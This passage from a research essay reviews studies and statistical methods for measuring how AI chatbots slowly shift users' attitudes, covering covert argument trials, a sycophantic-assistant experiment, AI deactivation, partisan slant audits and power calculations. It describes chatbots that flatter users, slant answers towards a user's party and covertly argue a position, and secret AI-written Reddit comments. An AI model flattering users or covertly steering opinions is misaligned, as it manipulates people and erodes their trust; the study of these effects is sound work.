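Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but people's use of AI can continue for much longer. The model of accumulation gives a rough estimate of the effect after a year if people meet covert arguments at a steady rate. If each shift fades at a constant rate, with 40% left after a month, 0.034 SD at eight weeks grows to only about 0.04 SD after a year. If 14% of each shift is permanent, it grows to about 0.09 SD. An effect of about 0.19 SD would require 40% of each shift to be permanent, which the ten-month follow-up of overt persuasion makes unlikely. On these assumptions, even a year of covert argument has less effect than a single recent overt conversation, which supports Kalla. A user who trusts the chatbot more every month could shift further, but in the earlier example, where trust gradually doubled the weekly effect, the total after a year would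 be only about 0.07 SD.

A bigger reason for caution is that Kalla's chatbot argued against people's views, whereas commercial chatbots seem to agree with them. ChatGPT's personalised answers leaned towards the user's own party before the midterms. CITP Blog reports a similar lean of 0.08 SD in the repeat audit, though this time it was not statistically significant (p = .07). People may dismiss contrary arguments and accept congenial ones uncritically, but someone who already agrees has less room to move. A trial of contrary arguments can't show which of these matters more, and its outcome measure could not detect the most obvious risk of an agreeable chatbot, which is that people on both sides become surer of what they already think.

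Kalla's criticism of survey experiments extends to his own work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The field trial gives good reason not to use such results to forecast what chatbots will do to public opinion. It is weaker evidence about ambient influence in general, because it covers one policy and one kind of slant, and participants may have treated its research chatbot differently from the one they normally use.

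### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters, such as relationships or everyday habits, with an AI every other day. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning, a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version questioned what the user said. The three versions otherwise had the same instructions on tone and style. The fourth group had no AI conversations.

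The trial therefore contains two of the contrasts. Comparing the sycophantic and neutral groups shows the effect of agreement, and comparing any of the AI groups with the fourth group shows the effect of having the conversations. The main results concern agreement. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's (0.19 SD). They were also less satisfied with their social life outside the study than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD).

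These effects are several times larger than Kalla's, and the obvious explanation is greater exposure. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to bring a personal problem every other day, and the AI agreed with them every time. Participants couldn't avoid the treatment by talking about something else; they would have had to leave the study. Kalla's objection to survey experiments also applies here, because the trial measures how about ten agreeable conversations affect the people who have them, but not how many people would have them outside the study.

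There is reason to think many would. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. A chatbot can contradict its users only when they raise a subject, and doing so may drive them away. Agreeing with them is more likely to keep them talking. However, participants chose after short conversations, so the experiment doesn't show which version they would prefer after a month.

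The evidence that the effects accumulated is weaker than the words "Over Time" in the paper's title suggest. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then stayed about the same. This would happen if the shift faded quickly, and so soon reached its ceiling, or if participants simply liked the product. Participants were asked about the AI they had been assigned, so the sycophantic and neutral groups were rating different products. The sycophantic group may have preferred a pleasanter adviser from the first session without changing their view of AI advice in general.

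Of the measures taken after every session, only the feeling of being understood by the AI rose over the three weeks. It rose in both groups, but more steeply in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Because participants were randomly assigned, the widening gap is evidence of a cumulative effect. The researchers reset the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbot could not accumulate information about its users, and the change must have been in the users themselves.

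The sycophantic AI had no statistically significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt understood by other people, or how willing they were to admit that they might be wrong. The only clear effect on life outside the chat was a drop in social satisfaction, which Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered as an exploratory measure. With about 340 people in each group, the interval for this drop runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.35 SD. They attribute the drop to the AI making people feel almost as well understood as their friends did. The gap in feeling understood had shrunk from 0.56 points to 0.13, and it statistically accounted for 41% of the effect. But the study randomised only which AI people used. People who were already having a bad month with their friends could have reported both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction, whatever the chatbot did.

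### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study how AI affects its regular users by taking it away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. They randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without for one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Because both groups lost access, participants had a harder time guessing the study's purpose, and the two groups had more similar reasons to drop out.

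Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with one day without it. The interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the evidence is fairly weak on its own. People in the 14-day group also reported having more social support (0.10 SD) and dealing with more people face to face (0.18 SD). Their general well-being, emotional state and time spent working did not change significantly.

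The daily reports are more relevant to slow influence. The weather or the day of the week could have affected each evening's answers, but these were the same for both groups. The difference between the groups grew by 0.014 SD a day for the number of social interactions and by 0.024 SD a day for time spent socialising. At that rate, the difference in socialising time would grow by about a third of an SD over two weeks. An average over the whole fortnight would hide most of this growth, which is why the overall difference in socialising time (0.13 SD) was not statistically significant even though the growth was.

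Hardly any of this can be due to persuasion. Productivity was the most frequent purpose of using ChatGPT for 84% of the participants, and 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the 14-day group described asking friends and colleagues the questions they would normally have put to AI. The effect therefore seems to come from whom people talk to, and a comparison between slanted and unslanted chatbots would have missed it. Whom people talk to could also affect their opinions. If the purchasing employee goes back to asking her colleagues about the supplier, she will hear their views again.

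However, participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Someone who has just given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel more connected and answer accordingly. The number of people they met was also self-reported, though it is a little harder to misjudge.

Two weeks after people could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD. The effect may have lasted or even grown, but 76% of the 14-day group answered the follow-up, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If lonelier people in the 14-day group were less likely to respond, the 0.16 SD difference would overstate the effect. Researchers can calculate how much such unequal dropout could distort the result. The 14-day group also reported still using AI less, but usage records shared by 326 people show no significant difference in messages or time, so it is unclear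 whether people's behaviour had changed or only their impression of it.

#### What removal can miss

If a year of AI conversations has changed the purchasing employee's opinion of a supplier, taking the AI away will not immediately restore her old opinion. With the steady fading assumed in the earlier examples, about 65% of the accumulated shift would remain after two weeks. A shift of 0.10 SD would then produce a difference of only 0.035 SD between people who had stopped and people who had carried on, which is far too small for a trial with 625 people to detect. If part of the shift is permanent, even a very long break will not reveal that part.

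Deactivation is better for measuring effects that depend on current use, such as having more time or needing to ask a colleague. A trial could find a clear change in someone's social life and none in her politics, but the second result would be weak evidence about whether AI had influenced her politics over the previous year. Zhao and colleagues did find that loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. They suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. But the study did not randomise account age, and early adopters may differ from later users in many other ways.

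The result also applies only to people who were willing to stop using AI. People who felt they couldn't work for two weeks without ChatGPT, or for whom $40 a week was too little, would not have joined, and AI may affect them most. Among users who did join, the intention-to-treat effect may slightly understate the effect of complete abstinence, because a determined participant might have found a device or service that the software did not cover.

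### When everyone in the trial uses AI

A trend over time in a randomised trial is no better evidence than one in a before-and-after survey unless some participants used AI less or not at all.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The trial randomly assigned a third of them to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, a third to one with a profile of them drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third to one with no personal information. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure, more than personalisation, drove the changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people.

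The claim about personalisation is based on random assignment, while the claim about exposure is based on a trend that all three groups shared. To illustrate the difference with invented scores, suppose participants rate from 0 to 100 how willing they are to take a personal problem to a friend, and a fourth group fills in the same surveys without talking to any AI.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 5 | Change |
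|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised chatbot | 60 | 53 | −7 |
| Chatbot without personal information | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Surveys only, no AI | 60 | 56 | −4 |

Personalisation lowers willingness by 1 point, and talking to the ordinary chatbot lowers it by 2. Willingness would have fallen by the other 4 points anyway, perhaps because people grew tired of the questions or because thinking about relationships every day reminded them of friends who had let them down. Without the bottom row, researchers would see a fall of 6 or 7 points and might attribute the whole fall to the AI.

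How much the lack of a control group matters depends on the outcome. People are unlikely to come to feel close to a particular chatbot without talking to it, so repeated exposure is a plausible explanation for closeness even without a control group. Akbulut and colleagues also report that seeking advice from AI can influence people's stated willingness to seek it from other humans. That willingness can change for many reasons, and a five-day trend among people who all talked to AI can't separate them. The subject of the conversation also changed every day, from setting boundaries to repairing damaged relationships. If everyone took the subjects in the same order, the change of subject might explain a difference between Monday and Friday.

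This trial could have missed small effects of personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues planned the trial around 0.30 SD as the smallest difference that would matter, and aimed for about 1,140 participants. With 992, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups is about 0.15 SD. A true effect of 0.10 SD, the size of the partisan lean in ChatGPT's answers or of the drop in loneliness without AI, would reach statistical significance only about one time in four, and less often after correcting for the number of tests. A week of daily advice can produce a shift that matters across millions of users but that a trial of this size fails to detect.

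The same problem is more serious in a longer data set with more political content. For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults in spring 2025. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large) and kept to one topic throughout: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The conversations were fairly combative. On-screen cards encouraged participants to challenge the AI, and the model had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in their opening message and never let them change the subject.

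Because of the lottery, researchers can compare models, for instance to see whether people who spent four weeks with Claude changed their minds more than people with Mistral. But everyone talked to an AI, so a heatwave or a news story could explain any overall trend in opinions on climate change. The study measured opinion change by asking participants after each session to rate, from 1 to 100, how far the conversation had altered their views. People may not judge this accurately, since most people in the autocomplete experiments did not notice that their views had moved.

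Most people also left before the end. Of the 2,644 who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 remained after quality checks. The same 770 people were followed throughout, so the trend can't come from a change in who was answering. But if people who found the arguments tiresome quit after a week or two, those who stayed would be the ones coming to like the AI more, and their average would rise even if the typical participant had come to like it less.

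Studies of real use can run for much longer, but they usually don't assign people at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 again about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. That fits the deactivation trial, but the influence could also run the other way, with people turning to an AI companion because they were already losing touch with their friends. The researchers used a statistical correction for the 63% who did not return, but that kind of correction cannot show how the remaining users would have felt without the companion.

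*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, in a review of methods for studying AI use over time, that conversation logs have the same weakness. They cover many subjects and kinds of user, and follow people in conditions that no laboratory can reproduce, but they aren't designed to show causes. A company that holds such logs could change this without asking anyone to give up AI. It could randomly switch one feature, such as memory, on or off for each new user and survey both groups over the following year. The difference between the groups' answers would show the feature's effect.

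## Measuring what people actually heard from the AI

The covert arguments in Kalla's trial may have had little effect because people resisted them or because few people encountered them. To tell such explanations apart, researchers need a record of each person's exposure, meaning how often the AI discussed the topic with them, how much it said and with what slant.

### Receiving and accepting

Kalla's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who set it out in 1992. If people who never receive the message stay unaffected, then

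average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those people.

Suppose a conversation moves people by 0.36 SD, as Kalla's overt one did, but only 5% of users have it. The average across all users then moves by 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018 SD. A weak message that reaches everyone and moves them by 0.018 SD produces the same average, and a trial of Kalla's size would probably find no significant effect in either case. But if half of all users took up the topic, perhaps before an election, the first average would rise tenfold, to 0.18 SD, while wider reach could not raise the second because the message already reaches everyone.

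Chen and colleagues, who applied Zaller's model to chatbots in 2025, tested how hard the first step is by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers still estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favours chatbots because the researchers assumed that a chatbot works as well outside a survey as inside one, while an advertisement keeps only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts. At the panel's median guess of 14%, video advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

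Ambient influence needs no advertisement, because the user starts the conversation.

### Building an exposure record

Researchers can collect conversations by asking participants to donate their chat logs or install a browser extension that records what they ask and what the AI answers. An extension on an office computer misses conversations on a phone, and people may withhold chats that embarrass them. The way researchers obtain conversations can change the result severalfold. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) covers 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Politics came up in 3.3% of conversations in the largest collection, whose users had agreed to data collection before using ChatGPT, and in 18.7% of those in a collection of chats that users had chosen to share publicly.

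The next task is to find the conversations on the topic. Zu used an AI model to classify messages and compared its labels with those of human coders on 3,000 messages. The model flagged 92% of the messages that the humans considered political (its recall), and the humans considered 77% of the messages it flagged political (its precision). But 43% of the test messages were political, and precision usually falls when a topic is rarer. Suppose 100 of an office's 10,000 messages concern one supplier. If a classifier finds 92 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, it returns 198 irrelevant messages, and less than a third of what it flags is about the supplier. Researchers therefore need to check a sample of flagged messages from the log they are studying.

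Zu classified only what users wrote, which suits a study of what people ask for. A study of influence also needs the assistant's replies, since an assistant can bring up a supplier without being asked. Omissions are harder to find because a search for a supplier's name will miss the conversations in which the assistant left it out. Researchers have to look for every request where the assistant could reasonably have mentioned that supplier.

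Judges rate the slant of each answer without knowing which version of the AI produced it, since judges who knew might see the bias they expected. Blinding is difficult when the AI has a memory, because an answer that mentions the user's job reveals which version wrote it.

Most studies of this size use AI judges, and researchers should compare the judges' ratings with those of people from both sides of the issue. Agreement between two AI judges is not enough, since both may make the same mistake. Zu's two models agreed well on whether a message was political, but the main model matched the human coders on the exact topic only 61% of the time.

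Finally, a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and researchers have to allow for this variation. If two answers given without memory typically differ by 0.5 points in slant, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, then memory accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.6 points.

### What the Princeton audits measured

The two Princeton audits of November 2026 included most of these steps. A browser extension sent the same election questions to each participant's ChatGPT account, such as where the Ohio Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants read the answers before sharing them and could hide any part. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being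 told whether memory was on.

| | Before the election (31 October–3 November) | After the election (11–14 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 160 | 167 |
| Difference due to memory, beyond run-to-run variation | 0.12 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Lean towards the user's own party with memory on | 0.10 SD (p < .05) | 0.08 SD (p = .07) |
| Average distance of answers from neutral | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |
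| Participants with political chats in their history, according to ChatGPT | 41% | 50% |

The difference due to memory counts movement in either direction, and it was clear in both audits (p < .001). Only the lean towards the user's party shows which way answers moved. In the second audit, the p-value for this lean (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect) was just above the usual 5% threshold. But the two audits' estimates of the lean, 0.08 and 0.10 SD, are almost the same, so the second audit gives little reason to think the lean had gone away.

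All of these effects are small. CITP Blog puts the first audit's 0.12 SD at roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. It also reports that answers to a set of news questions averaged 0.93 points to the Democratic side of neutral before the election and 0.92 points after it. If that is right, everyone received a slant about nine times as large as the difference memory made, and comparing memory on with memory off cannot reveal how that shared slant affected opinion.

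However, the larger number, −0.93, depends more on the judges. If they rate every answer half a point too far towards the Democrats, the error cancels when researchers compare the two memory settings, but it shifts the −0.93 by half a point. The judges may also rate an accurate account of a bad week for one party as slanted against it. CITP's account of the second audit doesn't describe any check of the judges' ratings against those of human raters. The researchers also say their preliminary numbers may change as they refine the method.

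Earlier audits used invented users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions with three personas, two political and one neutral. *AI Pandering* (2026) had AI-driven personas discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, and found that both chatbots adapted their answers to the ideology they inferred. Personas make it easy to control what the chatbot knows, but a consistent political character may produce more personalisation than a real user's history, which also includes topics like recipes and spreadsheets. Princeton's use of real accounts avoids this problem.

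Even so, the Princeton researchers chose the questions, so their audits show what slant each person would get by asking about the election, but not how often that person asks. Zu's study counts political requests but doesn't rate the answers. A trial of slow influence needs both measurements for the same people, repeated throughout, because the company may update the model during the study.

### Two ways to misread exposure

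When researchers use an exposure record to compare the opinions of people who heard a lot from the AI with those of people who heard little, errors in the record usually make the AI's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose hearing the assistant praise a supplier raises an employee's rating of that supplier by 2 points. Of the employees the record marks as exposed, 77% actually heard the praise, and so did 7% of the rest. If the groups are otherwise alike, their average ratings differ by 2 × (0.77 − 0.07) = 1.4 points.

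The same thing happens when researchers measure the amount of exposure. If the errors are random, then

estimated effect = true effect × V/(V + E),

where V is the variance (the SD squared) of true exposure and E is the variance of the errors. If the errors vary as much as exposure itself, the estimate is half the true effect. Self-reports can distort it in the other direction. An employee who likes the supplier may remember more conversations about it, which would create a link between exposure and opinion even if the assistant had no influence.

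Undercounting exposure also inflates the result when researchers divide a trial's average effect by the share of people who were exposed. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, divided the change in the share of people donating by the assumed exposure, then adjusted for people who would have donated anyway. Using the same donations, it estimated that the rhetoric persuaded 0.94% of those it reached if it could have reached everyone, but about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of people.

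Even with a perfect record of what people heard, heavy and light users would differ for reasons unrelated to the AI, just as users and non-users do. The employee who asks about the supplier every week may manage its contract, and she may have chosen the supplier herself. Personalisation adds to the problem. If ChatGPT gives Democrats slightly more Democratic answers, the slant of the answers people receive will correlate with their opinions even if no answer changed anyone's mind.

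Random assignment can avoid this problem. Before the trial, researchers can record how often each employee asks about the supplier. They then randomly assign each employee a slanted or an unmodified assistant and measure the slant's effect separately for frequent and occasional askers. A larger effect among frequent askers would suggest that exposure matters, although they may also be easier to influence for other reasons. Grouping people by how often they ask during the trial is riskier, because the slant may change how often they ask.

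### Why persuasion is hard to find outside studies

The gap between these measurements and the large effects in persuasion experiments was hotly debated in 2026. All sides accept that paid participants often change position after talking to a persuasive chatbot. David Rand, a senior researcher on the 2025 election experiments, said in AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about 1 in 25 American participants switched their stated vote, as did about 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland. He added that stating an intention is not the same as voting. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also calls the real-world effects of persuasive AI uncertain.

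Sceptics find the explanation mainly in the first of Zaller's steps. Simon argues that attention remains scarce even though AI has made persuasion cheap. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* likewise argues that the total effect of digital content depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. If 5% of American voters had a conversation like Rand's and 1 in 25 of them switched, 0.2% of the electorate would change sides, or less if some had switched back by election day. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still follow little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

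Zu's figures support the sceptics on frequency. Someone who has five conversations a day and raises politics in 3.3% of them does so about once a week. Elections and voting made up only 4.8% of the political conversations in that collection, so this person would raise them about once every four months on average. By then, most of the effect of the previous conversation would probably have faded. Most political messages (65%) sought information or an explanation, and 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument.

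The best opposing argument also starts from the fact that people mostly ask for information. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain a race is already giving it the attention that a campaign would have to buy. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spends hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, and other voters who say they use chatbots for local races with little news coverage. These voters may have no opinion of the candidates yet and few other sources to check the answer against, so even a mild slant could matter more than it would in a presidential race, and national polls would not show the effect.

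Some evidence also suggests that AI arguments work on people who have not signed up for a study. University of Zurich researchers secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, users publicly credited 137 of the comments, about 1 in 13, with changing or seriously challenging their view. The users had not consented to the experiment, and the researchers abandoned it after protests. The result weakens the claim that AI persuasion is an artefact of paid surveys, but it does little to answer the objection about attention, because the forum's users had asked for counterarguments.

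The sceptics have the stronger case on campaigns that must first find an audience, but their argument applies less well to an assistant that people already consult. When the purchasing employee asks about her supplier every week, getting her attention is hardly an obstacle, and the open question is whether she accepts what she reads.

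## Detecting small changes in attitude

Even if the purchasing employee accepts some of what she reads, her opinion of the supplier may move very little. The 0.034 SD shift that Kalla found after eight weeks of covert argument would be about 0.7 points on a 0–100 rating with an SD of 20. Her answers ordinarily vary much more than that from week to week. Researchers can cancel out or account for much of this variation, which lets them detect the same shift with far fewer people.

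### Asking several questions

Suppose a survey asks employees how they feel about the supplier, and half of the variance in their answers comes from lasting differences of opinion. The other half comes from mood, careless clicking and how each person reads the question that day. Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between people, so the question has a reliability of 0.5.

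If the survey asks five equally good questions and averages the answers, the real differences stay the same size, but the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to a fifth. Reliability rises to 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83. Ten questions would raise it to 0.91, so the first few extra questions help most.

Errors also make an effect look smaller in SDs, because they widen the spread of answers. If an assistant moves people's real opinions by 0.05 SD, the answers to the single question move by only 0.035 SD, and the five-question average by 0.046 SD.

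Questions that are averaged together have to concern the same attitude. If an assistant changes only employees' opinion of a supplier's prices, and one question in five is about prices, the average shows a fifth of the shift. A reliable scale can also consistently measure the wrong thing, such as how loyal to their firm's partners employees want to sound.

### Using the first answer as a control

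Most of the differences between employees in December already existed in January. If researchers survey everyone before the trial starts, they can predict each person's last answer from the first, then compare the groups on how far the actual answers differ from the predictions. If the correlation between first and last answers is ρ, this adjustment removes a share ρ² of the variance in the last answers. For example, it removes 64% when the correlation is 0.8.

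Subtracting the first answer from the last is simpler than adjusting for the first answer but less efficient, because it assumes that an unusually high first rating would persist in full. If ρ is the correlation between the two answers, subtraction leaves 2(1 − ρ) of the original variance and adjustment leaves 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.8 the two are close (0.40 and 0.36). At 0.3, subtraction leaves 1.4 times the original variance, which is worse than ignoring the baseline, while adjustment leaves 0.91. *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, economist David McKenzie's World Bank summary of his own work, recommends adjustment for this reason when correlations are low.

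The number of people needed follows from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a comparison between two groups of n people, it is √(2(1 − ρ²)/n) in SDs. An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push about half of all estimates below the threshold. An effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors gives an 80% chance of detection, which is the usual target. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

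n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − ρ²)/d².

| Correlation between first and last answers | People per group to detect 0.034 SD | Smallest effect that 1,050 people per group can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline survey | 13,600 | 0.12 SD |
| 0.5 | 10,200 | 0.11 SD |
| 0.8 | 4,900 | 0.07 SD |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 0.05 SD |

The more strongly a baseline measure correlates with the outcome, the more each further improvement in that correlation reduces the sample a study needs. A baseline with a correlation of 0.5 cuts the required sample by a quarter compared with having no baseline, and raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the remaining sample by almost half. These figures apply when researchers assign individuals at random; assigning whole teams requires more people.

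The last column uses roughly the group size in Kalla's trial. With 1,050 people per group and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.026 SD, and a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.07 SD or larger. It would detect a true effect of 0.034 SD about one time in four. An estimate would have to reach 0.051 SD to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate that effect by at least half. These figures are illustrative because the correlation is assumed, and the actual precision of Kalla's trial or any other may differ.

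### Correlations over minutes and over months

*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) shows that combining several questions with a baseline survey can reduce the number of people a study needs. In its data on attitudes to abortion, single questions had an average correlation of 0.5 between surveys, while an index of several questions reached 0.9. By the formula, a study using one such question would need almost four times as many people as one using the index. The index's advantage is smaller if researchers use all the baseline answers to predict the later answer to a single question. The baseline answers accounted for 41% to 70% of the variance in single questions and 81% in the index, so a single question would require between 1.6 and 3 times as many people.

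The correlation was about as high five weeks after the treatment as after one week. But many people have held the same view on abortion for decades, and an employee's opinion of a supplier is probably less stable. Researchers planning a year-long trial need a correlation from similar questions asked about a year apart.

The correlation between two answers given in the same session can be badly misleading. For *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain to say on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own view. Everyone answered the question again afterward. In the control group, the two answers had a correlation of 0.94, which is high for a single question. People presumably remembered what they had said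 a few minutes earlier, and they were probably in much the same mood.

If researchers assumed a correlation of 0.94 when planning an eight-week trial, they would recruit about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.034 SD. If the correlation over eight weeks turned out to be 0.8, they would have needed about 4,900 per group, and their trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

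### Does the baseline survey change the result?

A common worry is that people who have stated an opinion will stick to it. For this reason, Frantzi and colleagues asked only one question about feminism and placed it among questions on social media and climate change. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston argue in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that survey experiments can measure attitudes both before and after a treatment without distorting its effect.

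In a long trial of AI use, a baseline survey may also change what people ask the assistant, a problem that a survey experiment would not reveal. A question about the supplier in January may prompt the purchasing employee to ask her assistant about it in February. The survey would then increase her exposure, and the trial would overstate the assistant's influence on employees who weren't surveyed. Broockman and colleagues likewise warn that a baseline survey might make people pay more attention to a topic.

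Researchers can hide the important questions among many others, as Broockman and colleagues did. They can also skip the baseline survey for a random part of each group, then check in the conversation logs whether the surveyed employees asked about the supplier more often than the rest. This check needs fewer people than comparing attitudes if the survey changes behaviour more than opinion.

### Averaging several follow-ups

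Asking the same people again on different days cancels errors that extra questions on one day cannot, such as the effect of a bad morning. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, showed that repeated measurement greatly increases the chance of detecting effects on noisy outcomes such as the profits of small businesses. He assumed that any two surveys of the same person are equally correlated. In that case, researchers who average k follow-ups and adjust for one baseline can replace 1 − ρ² in the formula with

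(1 − ρ)(ρ + 1/k).

For a single follow-up, this is the same as before. With three follow-ups and a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 0.36 to 0.23, and the number of people per group needed to detect 0.034 SD falls from 4,900 to 3,100. McKenzie also found that, under his assumption, researchers on a fixed budget get a more precise estimate by skipping the baseline and running two follow-ups when the correlation is below 0.5. For a good attitude scale, with a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, a baseline adds much more precision than a second follow-up.

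Real correlations usually depend on how far apart the surveys are. Suppose three follow-ups are only weeks apart and have correlations of 0.8 with the baseline and 0.9 with one another. The follow-ups then share more of the same errors, and the trial needs about 4,000 people per group instead of 3,100. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2020), in *Panel data and experimental design*, tested McKenzie's assumption on simulated and real data, mainly for analyses that subtract the baseline. Relying on the assumption made short studies much larger than necessary and long studies much too small.

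#### When the effect is still growing

Averaging several surveys also combines the effects at different dates, which is misleading if the effect is growing. Suppose an assistant has shifted opinions by 0.02 SD after one month, 0.04 after two and 0.06 after three. The average is 0.04 SD, a third below the final level. A firm that wants to know how far its employees' opinions have shifted by the third month would get the wrong answer, and surveying more people would not correct it.

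Averaging can even make the effect harder to find. Under McKenzie's assumption, with a correlation of 0.8, researchers need about 2,200 people per group to detect the average of 0.04 SD, but only about 1,600 to detect 0.06 SD in the last survey alone. Including the early surveys shrinks the average effect by more than it reduces the noise. *It's About Time* (2024) describes the same problem in companies' website and app experiments. Measures that use all the data since a person first saw a new feature can lose power as observations accumulate, and the best measure depends on how the effect develops. If people get used to the assistant and its effect fades, the average overstates the final effect.

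Researchers can use the last survey for the main result and the earlier ones to estimate the trend. Adding a second baseline survey would increase precision without mixing early and late effects. Under McKenzie's assumption and with a correlation of 0.8, it would reduce the required sample size from 4,900 people per group to 3,900.

Researchers can also put several follow-ups close together at the end, when the effect is unlikely to change much between surveys. But people may remember and repeat their earlier answers. Broockman and colleagues suggest interviewing people at randomly staggered times, or adding participants who have not answered the questions before.

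### Comparing only the people who raised the topic

Broockman and colleagues combined an index, a baseline and two follow-ups in a 2015 door-to-door experiment. They recruited 1,982 voters in Los Angeles County by post and surveyed them online. Volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center then visited the voters at home. The volunteers were to talk with a random half for about ten minutes to increase support for legal abortion and reduce stigma, and with the other half about recycling. The researchers resurveyed the people who had come to the door one week and five weeks after the visits.

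The abortion conversations had no detectable effect, and the confidence intervals excluded increases above about 0.05 SD, but the study was less precise than that limit suggests. The volunteers reached about 450 people, and about 80% of them answered each follow-up. If these people were evenly divided between the two conversations, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.046 SD, and the interval would extend about 0.09 SD on either side of the estimate. An upper limit of 0.05 SD therefore implies an estimate slightly below zero. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or more, which is larger than most of the shifts that matter here.

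The recycling conversation is the more useful idea for AI trials. It showed who in the comparison group would have come to the door, so the researchers could leave out everyone the volunteers never met. Including those people would dilute the effect, because the volunteers could not have influenced them. In one of the researchers' examples, canvassers reach 20% of voters and move those voters by 5 percentage points, which leaves a 1-point difference between the whole groups. Researchers need about 80,000 survey answers to detect that difference, compared with 3,200 if everyone in the analysis had been reachable.

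An AI trial can do the same if the altered and unmodified assistants behave identically until a user raises the topic. The users who raise it will then differ between the two groups only by chance. Suppose 20% of users raise it, so that an average effect of 0.034 SD across all users means 0.17 SD among those who do. With a correlation of 0.8, comparing the whole groups requires 4,900 people in each. Comparing only the users who raised the topic requires about 195 of them per group, which means enrolling roughly 980 people per group. A trial with about 1,050 people per group could therefore detect the effect.

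This works only if researchers select people by whether they ever raised the topic, not by how often, because the slant may change how often people raise it. Researchers also have to identify the topic from what users write, since the altered assistant may mention it more often in its replies. The result applies only to people who raise the topic.

### What an average can hide

A precise estimate of the average can still miss a change in attitudes. The employee might rate the supplier 60 in both January and December but become much less sure of her judgement. Her opinion would then be weaker, and a rival's sales pitch may change it more easily.

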